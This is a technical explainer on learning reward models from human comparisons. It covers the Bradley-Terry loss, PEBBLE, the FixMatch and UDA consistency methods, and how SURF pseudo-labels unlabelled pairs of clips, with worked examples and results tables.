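# Consistency regularisation for reward models learned from human comparisons

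## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and why comparisons are scarce

In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person watches pairs of short clips of a computer program's behaviour and says which clip in each pair is better. A neural network learns from these answers to score behaviour, and the program then practises until its behaviour scores well. Researchers have applied the method to simulated robots, video games and language models. The main constraint is the person's time. Several groups have tried to reduce the time needed with consistency regularisation, a technique from image and text classification in which a model learns to give similar predictions on an input and on altered copies of it. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) brought the technique to reward learning, so that clips nobody had judged could also contribute to the training.

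### From comparisons to a reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it receives a state, such as the joint angles and speeds of a simulated robot, and picks an action, such as how hard to drive each joint. The rule that turns states into actions is called the policy. After each action the environment gives a reward, which is a single number, and training adjusts the policy to maximise the return, the sum of rewards over time.

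For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a formula for that reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A formula that looks right can also fail. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reports that a simulated two-legged walker trained on a standard benchmark reward learned to get the maximum score while hopping on one leg. When 200 comparisons from a person replaced the formula, it walked on both legs.

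Christiano and colleagues replaced the reward formula with a reward model, a neural network that learns to score each step of an agent's behaviour. They cut the behaviour into segments, clips of one or two seconds stored as sequences of states and actions, and showed them to people in pairs. People could choose the better clip, call the two equal, or decline to compare them. The researchers used comparisons because people were more consistent when comparing clips than when rating them on a scale. They then trained the reward model to match people's answers.

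The link between step scores and answers is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952. Write σ⁰ and σ¹ for the two segments, R⁰ and R¹ for the reward model's scores summed over each, and σ¹ ≻ σ⁰ for "the teacher prefers σ¹". Then

P(σ¹ ≻ σ⁰) = exp(R¹) / (exp(R⁰) + exp(R¹)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R¹ − R⁰))).

When the two sums are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches one as R¹ increases relative to the other sum. Chess uses Elo ratings in a similar way, with the difference between two players' ratings used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

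Training makes the predicted probabilities fit the recorded answers by minimising the cross-entropy loss. Let y be 1 if the teacher chose σ¹, 0 if the teacher chose σ⁰, and 0.5 for a tie. The loss on one comparison is

L = −[ y · ln P(σ¹ ≻ σ⁰) + (1 − y) · ln P(σ⁰ ≻ σ¹) ].

Suppose a reward model scores the three steps of segment σ⁰ at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, which sum to 0.8, and the three steps of σ¹ at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, which sum to 1.8. The difference is 1.0, so the predicted probability that the teacher prefers σ¹ is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. If the teacher prefers σ¹, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the teacher prefers σ⁰, the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and the next update pushes the scores in σ⁰ up and those in σ¹ down. The strength of the push equals the error in the predicted probability, which is 0.73 when the teacher prefers σ⁰ and 0.27 when the teacher prefers σ¹.

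The probability depends only on the gap between the two sums, so adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change it if the segments are equally long. This is one reason to compare only segments of equal length. Small differences per step also add up over long segments and can make the predicted preference nearly certain. If the model scores σ¹ 0.1 higher per step over 50 steps, the gap is 5 and the probability that σ¹ is preferred is 0.993.

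The formula also shows why the method needs so many answers. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information about the clips' total scores. The loss pushes every step score within a clip equally hard, whichever moment the teacher was reacting to. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), lists working out which states and actions led to a preference as a general difficulty. The learner can do this only with many pairs in which the relevant moments vary.

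### What the answers cost

Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who took three to five seconds per comparison, and a training run took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. The simulated robots needed about 700 human comparisons, and the Atari games needed 5,500. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 labels cost about $36, compared with about $25 for computing.

That is little work for one run of one task, but the amount grows quickly. For the harder robot-arm tasks, Lee and colleagues allowed up to 50,000 comparisons, which would take a person 42 to 69 hours at the contractors' pace. The person also has to keep making comparisons throughout training, as the agent's behaviour changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the task, because the agent later reached situations that no comparison had covered.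 In Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies.

### The PEBBLE loop

Most later methods build on PEBBLE, which keeps the reward model described above but changes the training procedure around it. Three years after PEBBLE appeared, *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) still called it the most widely adopted backbone in the field.

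An untrained policy moves at random, so a person comparing two clips of it has little to choose between. For the first 10,000 steps, the agent therefore trains without comparisons and pursues novelty. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of the distance between the current state and its k-th nearest neighbour among the states visited so far, so unfamiliar states give a higher reward than familiar ones. By the end of this phase, its behaviour is varied enough for the first comparisons to be informative.

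Next the algorithm chooses which pairs to show the teacher. A common rule, which Christiano and colleagues had already used, is disagreement sampling. PEBBLE trains an ensemble of three reward models, draws a large batch of candidate pairs at random, and has each model predict the probability that the teacher will prefer σ¹. Under this rule, it keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the models predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, at least one is badly wrong and the teacher's answer will correct it. If all three predict 0.95, the answer will probably change them little. PEBBLE's default was a related rule, entropy sampling, which picks the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to one half. Park and colleagues later used disagreement sampling for both PEBBLE and SURF.

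The benefit of choosing pairs carefully depends on the task. Lee and colleagues found that both rules beat random choice on a four-legged walking robot but not on two simpler ones. In the 2017 experiments, disagreement sampling worsened performance on some tasks.

The teacher then labels the chosen pairs in sessions, and the program stores each pair with its label. On the two-legged walker, with a total budget of 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE sends the teacher 140 pairs every 20,000 steps. After each session, the three reward models train on all the comparisons gathered so far, using the cross-entropy loss.

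The agent keeps its past experience in a replay buffer, which stores every state it met, every action it took and the reward it received. Those rewards came from earlier versions of the reward model, so they are out of date once the model changes. PEBBLE replaces every stored reward with the current model's score. This relabelling takes extra computation, which Abdelkareem and colleagues name as the method's main limitation, but it adds no work for the teacher.

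Relabelling allows the last step, updating the policy with soft actor-critic. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) designed this algorithm in *Soft Actor-Critic* to earn reward while "acting as randomly as possible", so that the agent keeps exploring. One network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from a given action in a given state. Another, the actor, shifts towards actions with high estimates. The algorithm is off-policy, meaning that it can learn from experience collected by older versions of the policy, so it gets far more use out of each step than the algorithms in the 2017 work. But the critic learns from stored rewards, and without relabelling, the buffer would hold scores from different reward models, which would give the critic contradictory targets. After the policy update, the agent gathers new experience and the cycle returns to choosing pairs.

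Lee and colleagues tested the loop on three locomotion tasks, with ten runs of each. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE performed as well as soft actor-critic trained directly on the true reward. With the same number of comparisons, their re-implementation of the 2017 method did not perform as well as its counterpart trained on the true reward. When they removed parts of PEBBLE on the four-legged robot, they found that relabelling and the exploration phase both contributed to its performance.

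### Unlabelled pairs in the buffer

The replay buffer holds much more behaviour than any teacher will see. Any two segments cut from it form an unlabelled pair of the kind a teacher judges. An episode of 1,000 steps contains 951 different segments of 50 steps, so ten such episodes contain 9,510 segments and about 45 million pairs. Many of these pairs are nearly the same because the segments overlap.

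These pairs require no human time and no extra practice in the simulator, because the agent already had to collect the experience to improve its policy. As Park and colleagues point out, the set of unlabelled pairs has no fixed size, since the program can always draw more. PEBBLE uses the steps in these clips to train the policy, but it does not use the pairs that no teacher has judged to learn the reward. SURF was designed to use those pairs for that purpose.

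### Two test suites and a scripted teacher

Nearly all the evidence on these methods comes from two collections of simulated tasks. The first is the DeepMind Control Suite, which Tassa, Doron and colleagues built as a common benchmark for continuous control (*DeepMind Control Suite*, 2018). Preference-based methods mostly use its locomotion tasks, in which a two-legged walker, a running "cheetah" or a four-legged robot has to move forward. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. The cheetah's reward rises in proportion to its forward speed and reaches its maximum at ten metres per second. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so returns run from 0 to 1,000, which makes learning curves easy to read. *V-Simba* (2026) still describes the suite as a standard benchmark, but leaves out the easy tasks because they are no longer difficult enough.

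The second collection, *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), consists of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm on a table top, such as opening a window, pressing a button or hammering a nail. Each task has a detailed reward for training, but performance is measured by success rate, because the size of the reward does not directly show whether the arm did the job. An attempt typically counts as a success if the object ends up within a small distance of its goal, for example five centimetres.

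At some point Meta-World's maintainers replaced its original rewards with a new set, and papers then reported results from both as if they were comparable. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) ran the same algorithms on each version. One algorithm, trained on ten tasks at once, succeeded 26% of the time with the old rewards and 74% with the new. In preference-based learning experiments, the reward also determines the labels, because the teacher is usually a program that uses the reward to label comparisons.

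Such a program is called a scripted teacher. In its basic form, it adds up the task's true reward over each segment and picks the one with the larger sum, however small the difference. The agent never sees the true reward and has to infer it from the answers. Scripted teachers make experiments much faster, since a person would need 12 to 19 hours to answer the comparisons for ten runs of 1,400 each, and those runs would test only one method on one task. A scripted teacher's reward function is also known exactly, unlike a person's, so researchers can measure how much of that reward the trained agent earns.

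Scripted answers are less realistic than human ones. On the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues found that human answers ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, except on one task where people did clearly better, apparently because their instructions to favour an upright robot happened to guide the learning well. Each human result came from a single run, so these ratios are rough. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) considered a flawless teacher unrealistic and wrote scripted teachers that make mistakes for *B-Pref*, but most of the headline results in this field still come from flawless ones.

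### Feedback efficiency

All these methods try to improve feedback efficiency, meaning how well the trained agent performs for a given number of labelled comparisons. *B-Pref* measures it on locomotion tasks by dividing the agent's average return by that of an agent trained on the true reward, for each of several numbers of comparisons. If the first agent's return is 720 and the second's is 900, the score is 0.8. For the robot arm, *B-Pref* uses the success rate. A method is more feedback-efficient if it performs better with the same number of comparisons or equally well with fewer.

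The measure counts only the teacher's answers. It leaves out computing time, practice in the simulator and unlabelled pairs, which suits methods that replace human labels with computation. It also counts all comparisons equally, although longer clips give the teacher more information. In the 2017 experiments, longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. On Meta-world, the segments lasted 10 steps in the original PEBBLE experiments, 25 in *B-Pref* and 50 in SURF. A teacher who answers 1,000 comparisons therefore judges 20,000 steps of behaviour in the PEBBLE experiments and 100,000 in SURF, so the same number of comparisons can provide different amounts of evidence in different papers.

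## How consistency regularisation saves labels in image and text classification

A photograph of a cat still shows a cat when flipped left to right, and a favourable film review is still favourable when reworded. Researchers call an alteration that leaves the correct label unchanged an augmentation. Ordinary training uses augmentations to get more out of each labelled example. Consistency regularisation also applies them to unlabelled examples. A model should give the same answer for a photograph and its mirror image, even if nobody has labelled the photograph. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong, and training can reduce the disagreement.

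### How agreement spreads labels

A model can't learn the classes from consistency alone, since a model that answers "cat" to every picture is perfectly consistent. It needs labelled examples to learn what the classes are, and consistency training then extends those labels to other examples. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, explain this with a graph. Each image is a point, and a line joins two images if an augmentation can turn one into the other. Joined images share a label, so one labelled image determines the label of every image connected to it, even indirectly. Augmenting only the labelled images would reach only their direct neighbours.

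The graph also determines how many labels a task needs. Suppose the images fall into k connected groups of equal size and people label m images at random. The probability that a new image belongs to a group without any label is (1 − 1/k)^m. With ten groups and 40 labels, this is 1.5%. If weaker augmentations connect fewer images and the same data fall into 100 groups, it is 67%. Varied augmentations therefore save labels, provided that none of them connects two classes. This condition is harder to meet when nearly identical behaviours deserve opposite preferences.

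The theory fits practice only loosely because it assumes that every altered image could have occurred in the original data. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) point out in *FixMatch* that heavily altered images almost certainly could not have.

### Early versions

Bachman, Alsharif and Precup (2014), in *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles*, applied the idea to alterations of the network itself. Dropout, a standard training technique, switches off random units in a network, so each pass uses a slightly different version of it. Bachman and colleagues added a penalty for disagreement between these versions. The penalty needs no labels, so it also works on unlabelled data. In a test on handwritten digits with every label available, they computed the classification loss only for the complete network, so the altered versions were never trained directly on labels. The error rate was 1.08%, against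 1.05% for ordinary dropout.

Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, altered both the network and the input. In their Π-model, each image passes through the network twice, with different dropout and different random shifts and flips. The loss is the cross-entropy on the labelled images plus a weighted squared difference between the two predictions for every image. The weight rises from zero over the first 80 passes through the data. When it rose too fast, the network easily got stuck in a state where it could not classify the images meaningfully.

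The Π-model was tested on CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. When trained on only 4,000 labelled images, the network misclassified 34.85% of test images. The Π-model, which also used the other images without their labels, reduced this to 12.36%.

### UDA

Xie and colleagues' method, Unsupervised Data Augmentation (UDA), uses much stronger alterations. For images, it uses RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen operations such as rotation, shearing and colour changes. For text, it mostly uses back-translation, which translates a passage from English into French and back to produce a paraphrase. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, replacing simple crops and flips with RandAugment reduced UDA's error rate from 10.94% to 4.32%.

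Write p_θ(c | x) for the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to class c for input x, and x̂ for an augmented copy of x. UDA minimises

J(θ) = E_labelled[ −ln p_θ(y | x) ] + λ · E_unlabelled[ D( p_θ̃(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | x̂) ) ],

where E is an average over examples, y is the correct label and D(p ‖ q) = Σ_c p_c ln(p_c / q_c). This D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two predictions are the same. The symbol θ̃ stands for a frozen copy of the current parameters. The prediction on the original is thus a fixed target, and the gradient acts only through the prediction on the altered copy. The weight λ was 1 in most experiments. Xie and colleagues write the second term as a cross-entropy, −Σ_c p_c ln q_c, but with a fixed target the two versions differ only by a constant and give the same gradient.

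Some unlabelled examples have unreliable targets, so UDA masks, or leaves out, any whose highest class probability is below a threshold. The threshold was 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. UDA also sharpens the targets, making them more confident, by dividing the model's raw class scores by a temperature of 0.4 before turning them into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 2.5 and rescaling the results to sum to one.

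Training signal annealing is meant to stop a large network from memorising a few labelled examples long before it has learned much from the unlabelled ones. UDA ignores a labelled example whenever the model already gives its correct class a probability above a threshold, η_t. The threshold rises during training from 1/K, where K is the number of classes, to 1. For five classes, the slowest schedule starts at 0.2 and reaches only 0.27 halfway through.

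Xie and colleagues tested annealing on Yelp reviews with one to five stars, using 2,500 labels, six million unlabelled reviews and a network with random starting weights. Without annealing, UDA's error rate was 50.81%, almost the same as the 50.80% from labels alone. The slowest annealing schedule lowered it to 41.35%, so in this case the entire gain depended on annealing.

### FixMatch

Sohn and colleagues designed FixMatch as a simpler method with fewer settings to tune. Each training step on CIFAR-10 goes as follows:

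1. Draw 64 labelled images and 448 unlabelled ones.
2. Alter each labelled image lightly, with a random flip and a shift of up to 12.5%, and compute the cross-entropy between the model's prediction and the label.
3. Alter each unlabelled image in the same light way and compute the model's class probabilities.
4. If the highest probability is at least 0.95, adopt that class as the image's pseudo-label. Otherwise, leave the image out of this step.
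5. Alter the same unlabelled image heavily, with RandAugment or a similar method called CTAugment, and then blank out part of it. Compute the cross-entropy between the model's prediction on this copy and the pseudo-label.
6. Add the labelled and unlabelled losses with equal weight and update the model.

If q is the prediction on the lightly altered copy of image u, ĉ its most probable class, A(u) the heavily altered copy, n the number of unlabelled images in the batch and τ the confidence threshold, the unlabelled loss is

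ℓ_u = (1/n) Σ_u 1[ max_c q_c ≥ τ ] · ( −ln p_θ(ĉ | A(u)) ).

The bracket 1[…] equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. Early in training, few predictions reach 0.95, so the unlabelled loss starts small and grows as the model improves. The Π-model needed a gradual increase in the weight of this loss, which is unnecessary here. SURF later used a confidence threshold in a similar way for pairs of clips.

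The difference between light and heavy alteration was essential. When Sohn and colleagues generated the pseudo-labels from heavily altered images, training diverged. When they altered both copies lightly, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, barely better than guessing among ten classes.

The threshold had a smaller effect. With τ at 0.25, every unlabelled image had a pseudo-label at the end of training, 6.4% of the pseudo-labels were wrong, and the test error was 6.40%. With τ at 0.95, 98% of the images had a pseudo-label, 3.5% of the pseudo-labels were wrong, and the test error was 4.84%. Raising τ to 0.99 made the pseudo-labels more accurate but reduced their number, and the test error rose to 5.05%. These figures come from a single choice of 250 labelled images, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

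### Soft and hard targets

UDA trains the model towards a soft target, a full set of class probabilities, while FixMatch uses a hard target, which gives one class a probability of 1 and the others 0. Suppose a model classifies an unlabelled photograph as cat, dog or fox. It predicts probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 for the lightly altered copy, and 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 for the heavily altered copy. The table shows how each kind of target would affect the second prediction. The last column is the target probability for cat minus the predicted 0.60. This difference is how strongly the gradient pushes up the model's score for cat.

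| Target | Cat | Dog | Fox | Cross-entropy | Push towards cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Soft, sharpened at 0.4 | 0.994 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Hard | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The plain soft target stops pushing once the heavily altered copy also gets 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. The hard target would still push with a strength of 0.15 at that point, and would continue until the model was certain. UDA's sharpened target pushes almost as strongly as a hard one. The thresholds matter more in practice for this photograph. UDA would use it immediately, because 0.85 is above its threshold of 0.8, while FixMatch would not use it until the model gave one class at least 0.95.

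Entropy minimisation pushes a model towards confident answers on unlabelled data by reducing entropy, a measure of how evenly a prediction spreads over the classes. Bachman and colleagues noted that the cross-entropy between two noisy predictions equals their divergence plus the entropy of one of them, so minimising the cross-entropy reduces uncertainty as well as disagreement. UDA freezes the target prediction, which removes the pressure to reduce entropy, but sharpening the target restores that pressure.

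If the photograph really shows a dog, a confident target trains the model on its own mistake and makes it surer of that mistake, a problem called confirmation bias. Sohn and colleagues found no significant difference between sharpened and hard targets once they used a confidence threshold, so they kept hard targets, which need no temperature setting.

### How many labels the methods saved

FixMatch reached 94.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels and 88.61% with 40 labels (four per class). A network trained on all 50,000 labels with RandAugment reached 95.77% in Xie and colleagues' experiments. The table compares error rates from the two papers with those of models trained on the same labels without the consistency loss.

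| Method and task | Labels | Labels alone | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch, CIFAR-10 | 40 | 64.5% | 11.4% |
| FixMatch, CIFAR-10 | 250 | 41.9% | 5.1% |
| FixMatch, CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 13.6% | 4.3% |
| UDA, ImageNet | 10% of the set | 41.2% | 31.2% |
| UDA, IMDb film reviews | 20 | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| UDA, Yelp reviews, five classes | 2,500 | 32.4% | 32.1% |

On IMDb, UDA with 20 labels slightly beat the best earlier model, which used 25,000 labels and had an error rate of 4.32%. Much of that success came from pretraining. Xie and colleagues used BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text, and trained it further on unlabelled film reviews. When the network started from random weights instead, UDA had an error rate of 25.2% with the same 20 labels. On the five-class Yelp task, UDA added almost nothing to this kind of pretraining.

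The savings in labels also required plenty of unlabelled data. With 250 labels on CIFAR-10, UDA's error rate rose from 5.4% to 23.2% when Xie and colleagues reduced the unlabelled images from 50,000 to 10,000.

Results with very few labels varied widely. Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch five times on the same 40 labelled images, changing only the random seed, and the error rate ranged from 5.5% to 13.3%. The choice of images mattered even more. With one label per class, median accuracy reached 78% when the labelled images were the most typical of their classes, but accuracy stayed at 10% when they were outliers. The researchers used a fully labelled dataset to find the typical images, so the 78% isn't achievable in practice with ten labels.

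Sohn and colleagues also ran UDA in their own code, where its error rate with 250 labels on CIFAR-10 was 8.8%, compared with 5.4% in the original paper. They found that training settings outside the method could have large effects, and that a poor choice of weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small, could raise the error rate by ten percentage points. They concluded that results from different implementations are not always directly comparable.

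### Gains without unlabelled data

A consistency loss can also help a model trained only on labelled examples, because it discourages the model from relying on accidental details. Lowell, Lipton and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data*, measured how much of UDA's benefit comes from this effect. On four text classification tasks, with ten labelled examples per class, they compared training a BERT model on labels alone, training it with the consistency loss on the labelled examples only, and full UDA. They averaged the results over five random choices of the labelled examples.

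Applying the consistency loss only to labelled examples gave between 20% and 48% of UDA's full improvement, depending on the task and augmentation. The exception was a task on medical trial reports, where back-translation made the results worse than training on labels alone. When Lowell and colleagues first trained BERT further on unlabelled IMDb reviews, the share of UDA's improvement rose from 22% to 74% on the IMDb task. BERT had already learned from the unlabelled text, so using it again in UDA added less.

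Comparing UDA with training on labels alone therefore overstates what the unlabelled data contribute. A fairer baseline would apply the same consistency loss to the labelled examples. Even so, unlabelled data accounted for at least half of the gain in the classification tasks without the extra pretraining.

Lowell and colleagues also replaced back-translation with a much cruder augmentation, which gave each word a 30% chance of being replaced by a random one. The resulting text was often ungrammatical, but on the three review datasets this method worked as well as back-translation or better. On the medical task, back-translation lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100, by 7.5 points, while random replacement raised it by 6. The translation programs had not been trained on scientific text, which may explain the difference. An augmentation therefore doesn't have to look natural,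 as long as it preserves enough of the evidence for the label.

The method failed on one task, marking the patients, treatments and outcomes in medical abstracts, where unlabelled data lowered the F1 score by 3.4 to 6.3 points. Crowd workers without medical training labelled the training set, while doctors labelled the test set. Lowell and colleagues suspect that the consistency loss amplified the crowd workers' errors.

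### Starting from a large pretrained model

Researchers still use these methods. *SemAlign* (2026) builds on FixMatch to train image classifiers that have to work on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, and *S5* (2025) uses FixMatch to pretrain models on a large collection of unlabelled satellite and aerial images. *Semantic Consistency Regularization with Large Language Models for Semi-supervised Sentiment Analysis* (Li, Liu and Chen, 2025) applies the idea to text. But the case for consistency regularisation is weaker when an image classifier starts from a model that has already learned from millions of pictures, as most now do.

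Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, tested FixMatch and three of its successors on two foundation models, CLIP and DINOv2. A simple classifier on DINOv2's unchanged features already reached 91.7% on CIFAR-10 with few labels, so they chose six harder datasets and tested two label counts on each. They adapted each model with two methods that train only a small number of added parameters, and compared FixMatch with the same adaptation on labelled data alone.

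On average, FixMatch did worse than training on labels alone in all four combinations of model and adaptation method. The gap was smallest on CLIP, at about two percentage points, and largest on DINOv2, where FixMatch averaged 47.6% and labels alone 56.0%. But on textures, scenes and aerial views, FixMatch won 11 of 12 comparisons at the higher label count and tied the other. It lost 14 of 16 on counting objects and judging distances, perhaps because heavily altering an image can change the correct answer in those tasks, for example by hiding an object to be counted.

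The test may also have disadvantaged FixMatch. Zhang and colleagues used equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled images in each step. Sohn and colleagues had used seven unlabelled images for each labelled one and found that a high ratio reduced errors considerably.

Unlabelled images could still help when several classifiers voted on their labels. Zhang and colleagues used both methods to adapt each of the two models to the labelled images, had the four resulting classifiers vote on every unlabelled image, and trained a new classifier on the votes without any confidence threshold. Average accuracy was 5 to 10 points higher than with labelled images alone, although part of this gain came from combining two pretrained models.

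Results on ordinary photographs are more favourable to FixMatch. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation*, also started from a pretrained model and trained only a small set of added parameters. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, FixMatch raised accuracy from 64.4% on labels alone to 77.3% with four labels per class, but added less than two points with 100 labels per class. Pretraining made a bigger difference than FixMatch. Sohn and colleagues, also with 400 labels but starting from random weights, had reached about 21% on labels alone and about 51% with FixMatch, which is still below the pretrained model's 64.4%.

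The reward models in the simulated robot experiments also start from random weights, so the 2019 and 2020 results are the closer comparison. Reward models for language models usually start from a pretrained network, which consistency regularisation improves less.

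## Pseudo-labels for unlabelled pairs of behaviours

Judging a pair of clips is a two-class classification task, since either σ⁰ or σ¹ is better, and the reward model already assigns a probability to each option. FixMatch's method therefore applies to reward learning with few changes. The reward model labels pairs that no teacher has judged, then trains on its high-confidence labels as if the teacher had given them. Park and colleagues built SURF on this idea. Later methods get the extra pairs from other sources, filter the labels differently, or get the labels from something other than the reward model.

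### SURF's training step

In each session with the teacher, SURF also draws unlabelled pairs from the replay buffer, usually ten per labelled pair, but 100 per labelled pair if the total budget is below 1,000 comparisons. On the two-legged walker with a budget of 100, the teacher labels ten pairs per session and SURF adds 1,000 unlabelled ones. SURF selects the teacher's pairs by disagreement sampling and the unlabelled pairs at random.

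Each update of the reward model then goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of B labelled pairs and μB unlabelled pairs.
2. Shorten the clips of each labelled pair by temporal cropping and keep the teacher's label y.
3. For each unlabelled pair, compute the two preference probabilities from the full clips. Take the more probable answer as the pseudo-label ŷ and call its probability c.
4. Crop the clips of each unlabelled pair in the same way.
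5. Compute the cross-entropy loss L on the cropped pairs, leaving out every unlabelled pair for which c is not above τ.
6. Multiply the unlabelled loss by λ, add it to the labelled loss and update the model.

If σ̂⁰ and σ̂¹ are the cropped clips, the whole objective is

L_SSL = E_labelled[ L(σ̂⁰, σ̂¹, y) ] + λ · E_unlabelled[ 1[c > τ] · L(σ̂⁰, σ̂¹, ŷ) ].

The program recomputes the pseudo-labels at every update, so a pair can enter the loss, drop out or change its label as the model changes.

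At τ = 0.99, only pairs the model is already nearly sure about count. A pair at the threshold has a loss of 0.01, and its gradient with respect to each score has a magnitude of only 0.01. According to *PbRL*, a Chinese-language blog post that summarises the reviews, one of the paper's reviewers asked how such pairs could help and was told that high thresholds were well established in semi-supervised learning.

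Cropping, which is SURF's consistency element, suggests a more specific answer, because the label comes from the full clips and the loss from the cropped ones. Suppose σ¹ scores higher than σ⁰ by the same small amount at each of 60 steps, and the total gap gives a probability of 0.99. Cropping both clips to 45 steps reduces the gap by a quarter and the probability to 0.97, so the push triples. If the whole gap comes from the last ten steps of σ¹, a crop that keeps only the first 45 steps removes it. The probability falls to 0.5 and the push rises to 0.5, fifty times its strength on the full clips. The model then has to learn to distinguish the clips by their earlier steps. This helps only if the label is still correct for the cropped clips.

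Park and colleagues tested the three settings on the two-legged walker with 100 comparisons, using five runs for each value.

| Setting | Values tested | Value used | Effect on the agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled pairs per labelled pair, μ | 1, 2, 4, 7 | 4 | Small, slightly worse at 7 |
| Confidence threshold, τ | 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.999 | 0.99 or 0.999 | Small, except that 0.95 was worst |
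| Weight of the unlabelled loss, λ | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 | 1 | Larger than for μ or τ |

They suspect that at μ = 7 the reward model overfits to the unlabelled pairs. They used τ = 0.999 for the cheetah and for two robot-arm tasks, opening a window and sweeping an object into a hole, and 0.99 for the rest. When the agent received camera images instead of joint angles and speeds, they lowered μ to 1 and, except on the cheetah, λ to 0.1. The tests cover only one task, so they provide little evidence about how sensitive the other tasks are.

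In the commands that Park and colleagues published with their code, SURF and PEBBLE also differ in a setting called reward_update, which appears to limit the rounds of reward-model training after each session. The setting is 1,000 for SURF and 50 for PEBBLE on the walker, and 20 for SURF and 10 for PEBBLE on the robot arm's hammering task. Unless training usually stops well before the limit, some of SURF's advantage on the walker could come from longer training.

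### What the threshold demands

Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the gap between the two summed rewards gives

R¹ − R⁰ = ln( P / (1 − P) ).

A probability of 0.99 requires a gap of ln 99, or 4.60, between the total predicted rewards of the two clips. For each threshold that Park and colleagues tested, the table gives this gap and the average difference per step that produces it. SURF computes pseudo-labels on clips of 60 steps, while the original PEBBLE experiments on Meta-World used clips of 10.

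| τ | Gap in summed reward | Per step, 60-step clips | Per step, 10-step clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.049 | 0.29 |
| 0.97 | 3.48 | 0.058 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.077 | 0.46 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.115 | 0.69 |

SURF's reward model keeps every step's reward between −1 and 1, so the total rewards of two 60-step clips can differ by at most 120. A threshold of 0.99 requires less than 4% of that difference, and 0.999 less than 6%. A difference of 0.077 per step gives a probability of 0.99 over 60 steps but only 0.68 over ten. The same threshold is therefore much stricter for short clips than for long ones, and a value that works at one length may not work at another.

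Park and colleagues suggest that SURF needs a higher threshold than FixMatch's 0.95 because there are only two classes, and the arithmetic supports this. If an image classifier gives one of ten classes a probability of 0.95 and divides the rest equally among the other nine, the top class's raw score is ln 171, or 5.14, above each of the others. With two classes, a lead of 5.14 corresponds to a probability of 0.994, which lies between SURF's two thresholds. However, if almost all of the remaining 0.05 goes to one other class, the top class leads it by only about 2.94, which is also the lead that a probability of 0.95 requires for a pair of clips.

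The threshold also affects which pairs SURF learns from. A pair passes when the model predicts a clear difference in total reward, as it might between a robot that walks and one that has fallen over. The teacher labels the pairs on which the models disagree. Pseudo-labels therefore probably improve the model's predictions more for large differences than for small ones.

### Confidence and calibration

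A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 99% of the answers it gives with a probability of 0.99 are correct. If the model is calibrated, a threshold of 0.99 would keep the error rate of the pseudo-labels below 1%. Park and colleagues judged the thresholds by the agent's return, which doesn't measure how many pseudo-labels were correct.

One reason to doubt the calibration is that confidence depends on the scale of the rewards as well as their accuracy. Suppose one clip scores 0.05 more per step than another over 60 steps. The gap is 3.0, which gives a probability of 0.953, so the pair fails the 0.99 threshold. If training doubles every reward, the gap becomes 6.0 and the probability 0.998, so the pair passes. The model still ranks every pair of clips as before and makes the same mistakes, but more of its predictions pass the threshold.

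Hard labels push the scale of the rewards upwards. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that a target probability of 1 requires an infinite difference in reward, which makes reward models prone to overfitting. SURF limits the reward at each step, which caps the gap, and the gradient that widens the gap shrinks from 0.01 at a gap of 4.60 to 0.001 at 6.91. But every pseudo-label still adds to this gradient, and a larger scale lets more pairs through the filter, so the process can reinforce itself.

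Large gaps are correct when the teacher is a program that never makes mistakes, because the better clip should then always have probability 1. A person's choices are less predictable. If someone would choose σ¹ seven times out of ten, the calibrated gap is 0.85. An overconfident model that gives σ¹ a probability above 0.99 would then train itself to be even more confident.

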